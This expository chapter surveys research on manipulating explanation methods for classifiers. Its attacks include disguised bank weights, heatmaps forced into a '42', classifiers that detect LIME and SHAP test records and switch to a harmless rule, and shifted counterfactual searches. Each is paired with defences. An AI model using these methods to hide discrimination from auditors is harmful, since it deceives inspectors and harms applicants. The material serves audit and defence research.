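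However, hiding one feature doesn't require reproducing a complete target. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) restates the result without requiring $d/D$ to be small. Slopes off the manifold are unconstrained whenever the manifold has fewer dimensions than the input space, even if only one fewer.

Yes-or-no features give the attacker even more freedom to change the explanations. If gender has only two recorded values, the records lie on two separate sheets, and the gender direction is perpendicular to both. The theorem then allows a second model whose decisions are the same, and so depend on gender just as much, but whose gradient for gender is zero at every record. The S-shaped curve from the earlier sections is an example, and its counterpart is a straight line between the same two values.

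### A bank with a tax column

Anders and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented bank that uses logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The bank codes men as 1 and women as −1 and scales income to lie between 0 and 1. Its total is

$$z=0.9\,x_{\text{gender}}+0.1\,x_{\text{income}} .$$

If the bank approves applicants whose probability is above 50%, it approves those with a positive $z$. Since $z$ lies between 0.9 and 1.0 for men and between −0.9 and −0.8 for women, the bank approves every man and refuses every woman. The gradient of $z$ consists of the two weights, and gender's weight is 90% of their sum.

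The bank now adds a third column for tax, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity $0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-x_{\text{tax}}$ is therefore zero for everybody, and the bank can add any multiple of it to the total. With a multiple of 1,000,

$$\tilde z=z+1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-x_{\text{tax}})=0.9\,x_{\text{gender}}+400.1\,x_{\text{income}}-1000\,x_{\text{tax}} .$$

| Model | Gender | Income | Tax | Gender's share of the total absolute gradient |
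|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| Disguised | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 | 0.06% |

Every applicant gets the same score as before, and every woman still gets a refusal. The weight on gender hasn't changed either, but the bank has made the other two weights so large that gender looks negligible beside them. An inspector who compared the raw gender weights of the two models would see no difference. But Anders and colleagues scaled each explanation to a total of 1, as people often do before plotting, and this shrinks gender's share to almost nothing.

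Any multiple above 2 puts gender last in the gradient, so the bank doesn't need one as extreme as 1,000, and a smaller multiple is safer when the tax figures are imperfect. For example, a man with an income of 0.5 should have a tax of 0.2. If his recorded tax is 1% too high, a multiple of 1,000 lowers his total by 2, and the bank refuses him. A multiple of 5 lowers his total by only 0.01 and still reduces gender's share to 11%. Real tax bills depend on allowances and bands, so a bank using them would have to be cautious, but a bank that calculated the tax column from income would avoid this problem.

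Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified. They first tried the method on two real credit datasets, but the licences did not allow them to publish the results, so they generated artificial applicants instead.

### What one applicant would see

In this example, the applicant is a woman with an income of 0.5 and tax of 0.2. The average applicant has an income of 0.25 and tax of 0.1, and there are as many men as women, so average gender is 0. Both models give the woman a total of −0.85, which corresponds to a probability of about 30%. For a linear total, integrated gradients and standard SHAP both multiply each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so they share two rows of the table.

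| Explainer | Model | Gender | Income | Tax | Gender's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Original | −0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 95% |
| Gradient times input | Disguised | −0.9 | 200.05 | −200 | 0.2% |
| Integrated gradients from the average applicant, and SHAP | Original | −0.9 | 0.025 | 0 | 97% |
| Integrated gradients from the average applicant, and SHAP | Disguised | −0.9 | 100.025 | −100 | 0.4% |

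All the explainers rank gender last in the disguised model. An inspector would learn nothing from their agreement, because the same pair of weights produces the misleading ranking in each case.

The inspector can see through the disguise by adding the attributions for income and tax. They come to 0.05 in the second row and 0.025 in the fourth, exactly what income had in the original model. Gender is again responsible for nearly everything. For the plain gradient, the inspector has to allow for the tax rate first. An extra unit of income brings 0.4 units of tax, so the combined slope is $400.1-0.4\times1000=0.1$. Even without these calculations, the raw numbers are suspicious, because two contributions of about 200 almost cancel and the total is only −0.85.

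Adding the income and tax attributions after running SHAP works less well if SHAP explains the probability instead of $z$, because the disguised model gives probabilities of practically 0 or 1 to copies with mismatched income and tax. With the average applicant as the only reference, gender gets −0.14, income 0.47 and tax −0.53. Income and tax add up to −0.07, so gender ranks first again, but its share is 69% instead of the original 97%. Grouping income and tax before running SHAP works better, because the explainer then always replaces them together. Every copy therefore obeys the tax rule, and the two models get identical explanations.

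A flip test also reveals the bank's use of gender. Changing only the woman's gender leaves her tax at 40% of her income, so the altered record is realistic, and both models change their decision from refusal to approval. If the inspector used an otherwise identical man as the baseline, integrated gradients would also reveal it, attributing −1.8 to gender and zero to the other features, with or without the disguise.

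Grouping is harder when many columns depend on each other in complicated ways. An inspector can look for a column that is an exact multiple of another, but a relation among nine columns, or a nonlinear one, is easier to miss. The bank can use each such relation to construct another quantity that is zero for all real applicants, then add any multiple of it to the model without changing their decisions.

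### The number 42 in every heatmap

For a neural network and a curved manifold, nobody can write down the twin by hand. Anders and colleagues approximated it by fine-tuning a copy of the original network to minimise

$$\sum_i\lVert g(x_i)-\tilde g(x_i)\rVert^2+\gamma\sum_i\lVert h_{\tilde g}(x_i)-h^t\rVert^2 ,$$

where the sums run over the training images, $h_{\tilde g}$ is the new network's explanation and $\gamma$, which they set to 4, is the weight on the explanation loss. The first term compares the new outputs with the old ones, which preserves the model's behaviour more directly than Dimanov and colleagues' loss did.

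The target for every image's heatmap was a picture of the number 42. The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). The manipulated heatmaps looked like the target on test images too. Their structural similarity to it was around 0.8, where 1 means identical.

Anders and colleagues report that accuracy changed by about 0.2%. That is right for the digits and clothing, but their detailed figures show a larger loss for the photographs.

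| Dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy of the manipulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97% | 98.84% to 98.96% |
| FashionMNIST | 94.72% | 94.48% to 94.68% |
| CIFAR10 | 92.47% | 91.53% to 92.08% |

The ranges cover networks trained against four explainers: gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and relevance propagation. In the illustrated examples, a single manipulated network produced the 42 under all three gradient methods. This is a stronger form of transfer than in the earlier heatmap experiments, because the false explanations shared the same content rather than just a lack of useful content. The paper reports no separate score for transfer between explainers and no tests of LIME or SHAP.

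The experiments confirm that ordinary training software can find two models with nearly the same decisions but different explanations. Because the outputs also changed slightly, the experiments don't confirm that the models differ only off the data manifold. The evidence on that point comes from the proposed defence.

### Keeping only the part along the manifold

If attackers can freely choose the normal part of a gradient, an inspector can discard it. Anders and colleagues' *tangent-space projection* replaces the gradient with

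$$\hat h(x)=P\,\nabla g(x),$$

where $P$ removes whatever points off the manifold at $x$. The remaining slopes describe how the output changes between neighbouring real inputs, so they depend only on the outputs on the manifold. Two models that agree everywhere on the manifold must therefore have the same projected gradient.

In the bank example, real applicants lie on a plane, and the normal direction is $n=(0,\,0.4,\,-1)$. To remove it from the disguised weights $\tilde w$, the inspector calculates

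$$P\tilde w=\tilde w-\frac{\tilde w\cdot n}{n\cdot n}\,n=\tilde w-\frac{1160.04}{1.16}\,n\approx(0.9,\ 0.086,\ 0.034).$$

The original weights give the same result. Gender's share is back to 88%, with 8% for income and 3% for tax. Gender's share is slightly below the original 90% because the projection spreads income's small influence over income and tax, even in the model that didn't use tax. The projected explanation describes the effect of a change in a real applicant's circumstances, but it doesn't show which of two linked columns the model uses.

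The calculation depends on knowing the tax rate precisely. If the inspector estimated it as 0.41, the projection would not fully remove the large normal weights, leaving about −8.5 for income and −3.5 for tax. Gender's share would be 7%, and it would again rank last. An attacker can exploit this by making the normal slopes as large as the noise in the data permits.

Another difficulty is that the plane in the calculation treats gender as continuous, but real records have only two values for it. Anders and colleagues' simpler method of estimating the manifold finds an input's nearest neighbours in the training data and fits a flat surface through them. In the bank's data, incomes differ by at most 1, while the gender values for men and women differ by 2, so a woman's nearest neighbours would all be women. The fitted surface would contain no variation in gender, and projecting onto it would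 delete gender from the explanations of both models. An inspector would have to add the gender direction by hand, or simply run a flip test.

Images do not have this problem. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a 30-dimensional surface to each image's neighbours. The projected heatmaps of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike, with little trace of the 42. This suggests that the fine-tuning mostly changed slopes off the manifold. The projected heatmaps were also less noisy and did well in a removal test like the one in the earlier heatmap experiments.

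The neighbour method failed on CIFAR10, where even the closest photographs show quite different scenes. For each class, Anders and colleagues instead trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses each image to a short code and reconstructs it. Small changes to the code produce small, realistic changes to the image, and the directions of those changes approximate the tangent space. The procedure took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for images of only 32 by 32 pixels. They considered larger collections such as ImageNet a computationally demanding and unsolved challenge.

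They also tested an adaptive attack that put the projected explanation into the explanation loss. On FashionMNIST, the resulting projected heatmaps resembled the 42 far less than ordinary heatmaps did after the ordinary attack, even when they raised the weight on the explanation loss from 4 to 9.

The defence worked against an attacker who knew about it, which is encouraging, but the attacker used only one training method. The guarantee also requires the two models to agree on the whole manifold, and a lender's inspector can compare them only on a finite set of records, if at all. An attacker could therefore add ripples, like those that fool a plain gradient, in the tangent directions as well. The ripples might change decisions for people whose data fall between the records, but a small dataset makes such changes hard to detect.

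### What a projection can lose

Alignment with the manifold might be a sign of a good explanation even without an attacker. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured the length of an explanation's tangent part as a fraction of its full length. On generated digits with a known 10-dimensional manifold in 1,024 dimensions, a random vector would score about $\sqrt{10/1024}\approx0.1$. The plain gradient of an ordinary network scored 0.31, gradient times input scored 0.40, and the gradient of a network trained to resist doctored images scored 0.68. Participants in a user study compared two explanations of the same digit and chose the better-aligned one as more structured 315 times and the other 143 times.

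The same study proved that training can produce badly aligned gradients without anyone tampering. A network can classify everything correctly while about half of its gradients lie in the tangent space and the other half are perpendicular to the manifold. A poor score is therefore not evidence of fairwashing. Even a random vector from the tangent space would score 1, so a good score is not evidence of faithfulness. If a table of applicants has no redundant columns, every direction is a tangent direction, so every explanation scores 1.

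The discarded part may also contain real information about the model. Mackey and colleagues studied a tool for language models that averages the slopes from a hidden layer to the final one to read out the words an internal state is leading towards. They proved that someone could alter much of this readout without changing the model's outputs. Yet when they restricted the averaged slopes to tangent directions, the tool worked substantially worse. In the middle and later layers, many of the tangent slopes cancelled in the average, and much of the useful signal came from the normal directions.

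They conclude that off-manifold slopes in a trained network are not arbitrary, even though the theorem doesn't constrain them. The network's limited capacity and its training favour simple functions, which carry some of the structure on the manifold over to its surroundings. Anders and colleagues projected explanations of the inputs, not averaged slopes between hidden layers, so the two results don't contradict each other. But projection has a drawback when nobody has manipulated the model, and an inspector doesn't know in advance whether anyone has.

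### Paths that follow the data

The straight line that integrated gradients follow may leave the manifold even if both ends lie on it. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, used an autoencoder to find a path that stays close to realistic images. If $\gamma(t)$ is the position on the path at time $t$, feature $j$ receives

$$\phi_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial\gamma_j}\,\frac{d\gamma_j}{dt}\,dt .$$

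The attributions still add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the path. In tests on images, the curved path made explanations clearer and more resistant to small changes in the input. Changing the input is a different attack from changing the model.

The curved path would not expose the bank. In a linear model each slope is a constant $w_j$, so the integral is $w_j(x_j-x'_j)$ for every path between the same two points. The bank's applicants also lie on a flat surface, which the straight line never leaves. The path method still divides the slope among the original features, and in the disguised model the slopes for income and tax are huge and have opposite signs. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, derive a different path from the model's gradients and propose a rule against contributions that cancel, but in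 a linear model no choice of path can remove the bank's cancelling pair.

Changing the baseline has more effect, as the example of the otherwise identical man showed. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that chooses the baseline so that the explanation lies in the tangent space. An inspector checking for discrimination has a more specific question and can answer it directly by using a baseline that differs only in the sensitive feature.

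### Shapley values on the manifold

SHAP's counterpart to projection is its conditional version, which avoids unrealistic copies. In the bank example, it gives the woman −0.9 for gender and 0.0125 each for income and tax, with or without the disguise. Frye and colleagues point out that conditional SHAP gives the same values for any two models that agree on all real data.

Conditional values can also be more accurate when nobody has trained the model to hide unfairness. Frye and colleagues generated records with 20 features in which the outliers broke the usual pattern in the first five. A detector identified the outliers perfectly, so a good explanation should have ranked those five features highest. Standard SHAP failed to rank them highest for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version failed much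 less often. Standard SHAP's artificial copies also broke the pattern, so the detector treated many of them as outliers.

Conditional SHAP still credits unused features, such as tax in the original bank model. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, proposed a compromise called ManifoldShap. It makes copies as standard SHAP does, then averages only over those inside a region $\mathcal Z$ of realistic inputs:

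$$v(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\;\big|\;(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in\mathcal Z\big].$$

Here $x_S$ are the applicant's known features and $X_{\bar S}$ are those filled in from other people. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside the region, their values of $v$ differ by at most $\delta$, however much the models differ outside it.

One test used a model that copied the first of two strongly correlated features and ignored the second. Conditional SHAP gave the ignored feature the higher score for more than 30% of the points, compared with 4% for ManifoldShap. A second test used a version of the model changed outside the realistic region so that the second feature mattered there. Standard SHAP ranked that feature first for more than half the points, while ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

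The larger the region, the more unrealistic copies it includes and the closer the method comes to standard SHAP, with all its weaknesses. But a small region excludes so many copies that correlations start to distort the scores. The bank's case is especially difficult because the realistic inputs form a plane with no thickness. Any region thick enough to contain a useful number of copies also contains some on which the disguised model's tax weight has an effect.

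Conditional SHAP is not completely safe from manipulation either. According to *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, attackers can exploit it off the manifold even when the conditional averages are accurate. Two models are guaranteed to have identical explanations only if they agree wherever data can occur, including on rare records. If an applicant has an unusual feature value, the average over people who share it may cover only a few possible records. Changing the model's outputs only on those records can alter the explanation while barely affecting overall accuracy.

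For decision-tree models trained on tables of personal data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting standard SHAP by default and discussing the conditional version when columns depend on each other by definition, as tax depends on income in the bank example. A large gap between the two would give an inspector a reason to examine the linked columns together, but it would not prove that the bank had cheated, because correlated features also produce such gaps in models that nobody has manipulated.

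## A classifier that behaves differently on the explainer's test points

LIME and KernelSHAP work only by querying a model with artificial records, so a lender can fool them without flattening any slopes. It can keep an unfair rule for real applicants and apply a harmless rule to any record that looks artificial. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built such *two-part classifiers* using unfair rules that decided by race or gender alone. Like Anders and colleagues' disguised models, these classifiers rely on the freedom to change a model's behavior off the data manifold.

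### How artificial records differ from real ones

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME mainly with texts and photographs, which LIME alters by deleting some words or greying out some patches. Tables of personal data have no obvious equivalent of deletion. According to LIME's documentation, the software draws a new value for each numerical feature from a bell curve with that feature's average and spread in the training data, and draws categories in proportion to how common they are there. By default it makes 5,000 such records for each explanation. It draws each feature separately, so the new records don't preserve the correlations between features.

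KernelSHAP fills in missing features using reference data called its background set. In Slack and colleagues' experiments, this set was ten cluster centres, each summarising a group of similar records. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, originally defined SHAP values in the conditional version. To make the calculation practical, they assumed that the features are independent, and this assumption produces the unrealistic records.

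LIME's records are easier to recognise. Slack and colleagues added random noise to the COMPAS records, much as LIME does, and plotted the real and noisy records together in two dimensions. The two groups looked clearly different, even though the plot discards most of the information in the records.

SHAP's records are harder to recognise, partly because of how KernelSHAP weights them. In its regression, all the copies that keep $k$ of the person's $d$ values have a combined weight of

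$$\frac{d-1}{k(d-k)} .$$

With ten features, this comes to 1 for the copies that keep nine values and 0.36 for those that keep five. Copies that differ from a real record in only one feature therefore count heavily, and many of them look real.

### Two rules and a detector

The classifier combines a biased rule $b$, a harmless rule $\psi$ and a *detector*, which is a further classifier trained to tell real records from artificial ones:

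$$e(x)=\begin{cases} b(x) & \text{if the detector takes } x \text{ for a real record,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The harmless rule uses a *decoy*, a feature that an inspector would not object to. If the detector works, nearly all the answers that LIME collects come from this rule. The surrogate then describes the harmless rule accurately, but the lender never applies that rule to real people.

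A simplified calculation shows how good the detector has to be. Suppose the sensitive feature $s$ and the decoy $r$ are both 0 or 1, each rule simply outputs its own feature, and the detector recognises a share $q$ of the artificial records, whatever they contain. The average output for an artificial record is then

$$(1-q)\,s+q\,r ,$$

so a linear surrogate gives the sensitive feature a coefficient of $1-q$ and the decoy a coefficient of $q$. If the detector recognises 90% of the records, the coefficients are 0.1 and 0.9. The decoy overtakes the sensitive feature as soon as $q$ passes one half. In an example that Slack and colleagues published for one COMPAS defendant, race had a LIME coefficient of −0.42 under the biased rule and 0 under the two-part classifier. The decoy's coefficient went from 0 to 0.42.

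### Results on three datasets

The version of COMPAS that Slack and colleagues used has 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The biased rule labelled every African-American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 American communities, and its biased rule predicted violent crime from a community's racial make-up. German credit has 1,000 borrowers, and its biased rule used only gender. These rules are as unfair as possible by demographic parity, because one group always gets the good outcome and the other never does. They are also much cruder than any real lender's model, but this means nobody can dispute what the correct explanation is.

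For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the decoys were invented columns of random zeros and ones, unrelated to race. With two decoys, the harmless rule predicted 1 if exactly one of them was 1. For German credit, the decoy was a real feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income. Slack and colleagues tested on a tenth of each dataset, so the German results come from only about 100 people.

| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German credit |
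|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, one decoy: decoy ranked first | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP, one decoy: sensitive feature not ranked first | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP, two decoys: sensitive feature not ranked first | 67% | 71% | – |
| Same decision as the biased rule, LIME version | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same decision as the biased rule, SHAP version | 91% | 75% | 80% |

The deception worked almost completely against LIME. Race or gender ranked second or third in LIME's explanations only about as often as features that neither rule used. Adding a second decoy made little difference, as LIME ranked the two decoys first and second for nearly every record.

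### Why two decoys worked less well against SHAP

With two decoys, SHAP still ranked race first for about a third of the COMPAS defendants. Slack and colleagues attribute this to additivity, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. This property requires a person's SHAP values to add up to the difference between the model's output for that person and its average output.

If both rules predict 1 for a defendant and the average output is 0.5, the defendant's SHAP values must add up to the difference, 0.5. If the detector recognises every artificial record, a single decoy gets the whole 0.5, and two decoys get 0.25 each because neither alone gives any information about the prediction.

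Now suppose the detector recognises only a share $q$ of the records, again regardless of content. Shapley values of a mixture are the same mixture of Shapley values, so race gets $0.5(1-q)$. A single decoy gets $0.5q$ and beats race if $q$ is above one half. Each of two decoys gets $0.25q$, which beats race only if

$$0.25\,q>0.5\,(1-q),\qquad\text{that is, } q>\tfrac23 .$$

A detector that recognises 60% of the records would therefore hide race with one decoy but not with two. Real detectors recognise some people's copies better than others', which would explain why the success rate fell for only part of the sample.

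Additivity can also leave a trace of race when the detector is perfect. The person's own record is real, so the biased rule decides it, and the SHAP values have to account for that decision. In the Shapley formula, the complete record enters each feature's value once, with a weight of $1/d$. If the harmless rule governs every other record, the result is

$$\phi_i(e)=\phi_i(\psi)+\frac{b(x)-\psi(x)}{d} .$$

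When the two rules disagree about a person, SHAP spreads the disagreement evenly over all the features. Race gets a small score, as does every other feature that the harmless rule ignores, so an inspector has no reason to single out race. This may be why the attack in Slack and colleagues' published SHAP example shrank race's score considerably without removing it.

### What the disguise cost

The last two rows of the table show the classifier's *fidelity*, the share of test records on which it made the same decision as the biased rule. The LIME versions had a fidelity of 100%. The SHAP versions had lower fidelity because their detectors misclassified some real records as artificial, so the classifier applied the harmless rule to them.

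For the datasets with random decoys, the fidelity gives a rough estimate of how often the detector misjudged real records. A random decoy agrees with the biased rule half the time, so if the detector misjudges a share $m$ of real records, the fidelity is $1-m/2$. A fidelity of 91% on COMPAS implies that it misjudged about 18% of the defendants, and 75% on Communities and Crime implies that it misjudged about half of the communities. If it made these mistakes equally often in both groups, the gap in demographic parity would have shrunk from 100 percentage points to about 82 on COMPAS and 50 on Communities and Crime. The perfect score against SHAP on Communities and Crime is therefore less impressive, because it was achieved partly by making the classifier much less biased on real records.

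An attacker may not always have to give up so much fidelity. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, repeated the attack on the same datasets, and their SHAP versions had a fidelity of 97% to 99% on Communities and Crime. Their figures for COMPAS (91% to 93%) and German credit (83%) were close to the original ones. They also scored the detectors by averaging their accuracy on real records and their accuracy on artificial ones. The detectors scored 99% against LIME and between 71% and 85% against SHAP, which fits the view that SHAP's copies are more realistic.

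Slack and colleagues also varied the detector's quality on COMPAS, measuring it by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the detector finds most of the artificial records and raises few false alarms. With poor detectors, both explainers correctly ranked race first. The attack began to work on SHAP at a score of about 0.45, but its effect grew gradually, and hiding race completely required a very accurate detector. LIME resisted the attack until higher scores, then abruptly became very vulnerable above 0.8.

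### Fooling one explainer but not the other

Slack and colleagues also used the COMPAS data to test each explainer on classifiers built to fool the other. The classifiers built against LIME did not mislead SHAP, but those built against SHAP misled LIME to varying degrees. The researchers summarise these results in one sentence without figures, so we don't know how often LIME was misled.

This is probably because a detector learns to recognise a particular kind of artificial record. One trained on LIME's noisy values learns to detect noise, but SHAP's copies contain few such values, so the detector classifies them as real and the classifier applies its biased rule. An inspector who ran both explainers on a classifier built to fool LIME would therefore have seen LIME rank the decoy first and SHAP rank race first.

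That seriously limits the attack. Dimanov and colleagues' retrained networks, by contrast, moved gender down the rankings of six explainers at once. Their penalty acted on the network's response to gender at real records, whereas a two-part classifier still responds fully to race there. The same limit probably applies to the plain gradient, which uses no artificial records. In a differentiable version of the classifier, the gradient at a real record would be that of the biased rule. Slack and colleagues left gradient-based explainers to future work, and they do not report a single classifier trained to recognise both LIME's and SHAP's records.

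Changing an explainer's settings helped much less than changing the explainer. LIME has a *kernel width*, which sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from the person's record. Slack and colleagues varied it from a fifth of its default value to somewhat above the default, and the attack worked equally well. Measuring distance in another way made no difference either, nor did giving SHAP 5 or 15 cluster centres instead of the 10 the classifier was built for. Replacing SHAP's background set with zeros strengthened the deception.

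In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) tried the attack on IME, an older explainer that also estimates Shapley values but samples its artificial records differently. They found IME "quite robust" without modification, even though they had built the classifiers specifically to fool it. Other work, such as *SHLIME* (2025), redesigns the explainers themselves.

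### The comparison with emissions software

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja compare the attack to the Volkswagen scandal. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, software in the cars detected official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 590,000 diesel vehicles sold in the United States had such software, according to the federal Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

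In both cases the test measures real behaviour, but only behaviour that the maker has reserved for tests. A car's emissions on the road correspond to a model's decisions about real people, and a two-part classifier discriminates openly in those decisions. Anyone who compared the lender's actual approval rates for men and women would see the gap at once.

Volkswagen's software had to detect that a test was under way, whereas a two-part classifier has to label each record as real or artificial on its own, without any signal that an audit has begun. If it labels an artificial record as real, it exposes the biased rule, and if it labels a real applicant as artificial, that applicant gets a decision the lender did not want.

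### Manipulating counterfactual explanations

Most of the same researchers later manipulated a different kind of explanation. A *counterfactual explanation* shows a refused applicant what change would have led to approval, such as €3,000 more in savings. It resembles what the Court of Justice suggested in the Austrian phone-contract case. Inspectors can also use it to check fairness by comparing the average size of the change that men and women need. The size of that change is called the cost of *recourse*.

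Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, studied methods that find the change by a step-by-step search. From the applicant's record $x$, the search looks for a nearby record $x'$ that makes

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x')-1\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

as small as possible. The first term is small when the model approves $x'$, the distance $d$ measures how much the applicant would have to change, and $\lambda$ balances the two. For a neural network, this quantity can have many separate valleys. The search usually ends in whichever valley it reaches from its starting point, even if there is a cheaper one elsewhere.

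Slack and colleagues trained networks to exploit this. Starting from real records, the search reached local minima equally far away for men and women, so an inspector would see that both groups needed equally large changes. After a small fixed shift in the starting record, the search reached a much closer minimum for men. In one illustration, changing a man's age by half a year was enough. A lender could add the shift to men's records and ask them for smaller changes, while an inspector running the standard search would find nothing wrong. Unlike a two-part classifier, the network needs no detector, because the lender triggers the different behavior by adding the shift.

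They tested four search methods on Communities and Crime, where the protected group was majority-Black communities, and on German credit, where it was women. The shift reduced the cost of recourse for the non-protected group by a factor of between 1.8 and 20. In the most extreme case, the average cost before the shift was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the non-protected group, and the shift lowered the latter to 1.8. The disguise was weaker with the DiCE method on Communities and Crime, where the costs before the shift were 49.6 and 42.6, a difference that might make an inspector suspicious. Some of the German credit figures are inconsistent. For one method, the published costs are 10.51 and 13.98, but the stated difference is 0.06.

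*Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, a 2021 workshop paper by the same four researchers, reports that the manipulated networks for Communities and Crime stayed within 1% of ordinary networks' accuracy. The fuller paper shows a larger loss for two of the four manipulated networks, and the largest drop was from 81.2% to 77.9%.

The most effective remedy was to start the search from a randomly shifted copy of the record. On Communities and Crime, with the method that had given the twentyfold reduction, the attack then reduced the change needed for recourse by a factor of only 1.2, and the manipulated network's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Searching over fewer features or using a smaller network also weakened the attack, though the smaller network was less accurate.

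All of these networks were trained against a known search method. Slack and colleagues argue that this is realistic, because agencies often publish their tests, as the EPA does for cars, and fairness audits may well be public too. They left open whether a network trained to fool one search method would also fool another.

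## Explainers rebuilt to resist a two-part classifier

A two-part classifier can hide its unfair rule only if its detector can tell an explainer's artificial records from real ones. Otherwise the lender has to apply that rule to both, and the explainer will reveal it. The early defences therefore made the artificial records more realistic, or looked for signs that a model had switched rules. Two papers from 2026 use no artificial records. Most published tests use the attack exactly as Slack and colleagues built it. This is a weak test, because a lender that knows which explainer the inspector will run can retrain its detector for that explainer.

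### Artificial records from a generator

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the artificial records in LIME, SHAP and IME with records from a *data generator*, a model that learns the relationships between features in the training data and produces new records that follow them. In their example, when ordinary SHAP hides the price of a large house, it fills in prices from its background set, and many of them are far too low for a house of that size. A good generator would mostly fill in high prices.

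The modified explainers, gLIME, gSHAP and gIME, can use any of three data generators: an autoencoder, a generator that samples from bell curves fitted to the data, or a generator made of random decision trees. The tree generator gave the best results overall. To make a record, it walks down a random tree and sets features to match the branches it takes. It then fills in the remaining features from the values of real records that reach the end of the same branch.

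This 2021 study included an adaptive attack, in which the attacker could train its detector on records from the inspector's generator. Most later studies did not include one. The table shows how often each explainer ranked race or gender first when the harmless rule used one decoy.

| Explainer | Detector trained on records from | COMPAS | German credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
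| LIME | LIME | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gLIME with trees | LIME | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| gLIME with trees | Tree generator | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| SHAP | SHAP | 43% | 10% | 18% |
| gSHAP with trees | SHAP | 93% | 28% | 24% |
| gSHAP with trees | Tree generator | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| IME | IME | 77% | 67% | 8% |
| gIME with trees | Tree generator | 75% | 64% | 0% |

On COMPAS and German credit, gLIME was a large improvement even against the adapted attack. gSHAP did well on COMPAS against the original detector, but once the attacker retrained, it found race less than half as often as ordinary SHAP had under its own attack. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the way gSHAP builds its samples is to blame. Unlike gLIME, which generates whole records, gSHAP combines some of the person's real values with generated ones, and the combination can be unrealistic even if both sources are realistic.

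gLIME failed completely on the Communities and Crime dataset. Many of the dataset's 100 features are shares of a population, such as the percentages of white and Asian residents, which have to add up to a fixed total. The generators probably fail to reproduce these constraints, so a detector could use them to tell generated records from real ones.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend IME for sensitive uses. It fills in missing values from actual training records, whereas their version of SHAP uses cluster centres. A centre is an average, so it can put 0.4 in a yes-or-no column, which immediately shows that the record is artificial. But IME found race for only 8% of the communities when there was one decoy (57% with two). It also needs more samples, averaging about 45,000 to explain a random forest on COMPAS, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. The tree generator reduced IME's sample counts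 by 28% to 51% in nearly all the tests, but with somewhat larger errors.

The table omits how often the adapted attack applied its biased rule. Against ordinary SHAP, the classifier applied the rule to 80% of the COMPAS defendants. Against gSHAP with trees, it applied the rule to only 43%, because the detector misclassified so many real people as artificial records. If those errors were equally common in both groups, the gap in demographic parity fell from about 80 percentage points to about 43. Realistic sampling therefore made the classifier discriminate less, even where it failed to expose the discrimination.

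An attacker can exploit this by using the biased rule only when the detector is fairly sure that a record is real. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested this strategy. With one decoy and the required confidence raised from 50% to 60%, the biased rule applied to 28% of defendants, and gLIME with trees never ranked race first. A 28-point gap would still be serious. The results vary between runs: at 50%, gLIME ranked race first for 75% of defendants in this second run, compared with 100% in the table.

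They argue that a few exposed cases would be enough to raise the alarm. That would be true if race ranked first only in models that use it, but with realistic sampling, a first-place ranking is weaker evidence that a model uses race.

### Credit for features the model never reads

Perfectly realistic sampling gives the conditional Shapley values from the first section, which can credit gender in a model that reads only occupation. The size of that credit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two. Suppose both are coded 0 or 1, applicants are split evenly on each, and the model approves everyone in occupation 1 and nobody else. Consider a man in occupation 1, with men coded as 1. Knowing only that the applicant is a man raises his expected chance of approval from $\tfrac12$ to $(1+\rho)/2$. In half of the possible orders gender comes first and gets that increase. In the other half,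 occupation has already settled the decision. Therefore

$$\phi_{\text{gender}}=\frac12\left(\frac{1+\rho}{2}-\frac12\right)=\frac{\rho}{4},\qquad \phi_{\text{occupation}}=\frac12-\frac{\rho}{4}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, gender gets a score of 0.2 and occupation gets 0.3. For a model that uses only gender, the scores would be reversed. The difference between the two models' explanations shrinks as the correlation grows, and at $\rho=1$ the explanations are the same.

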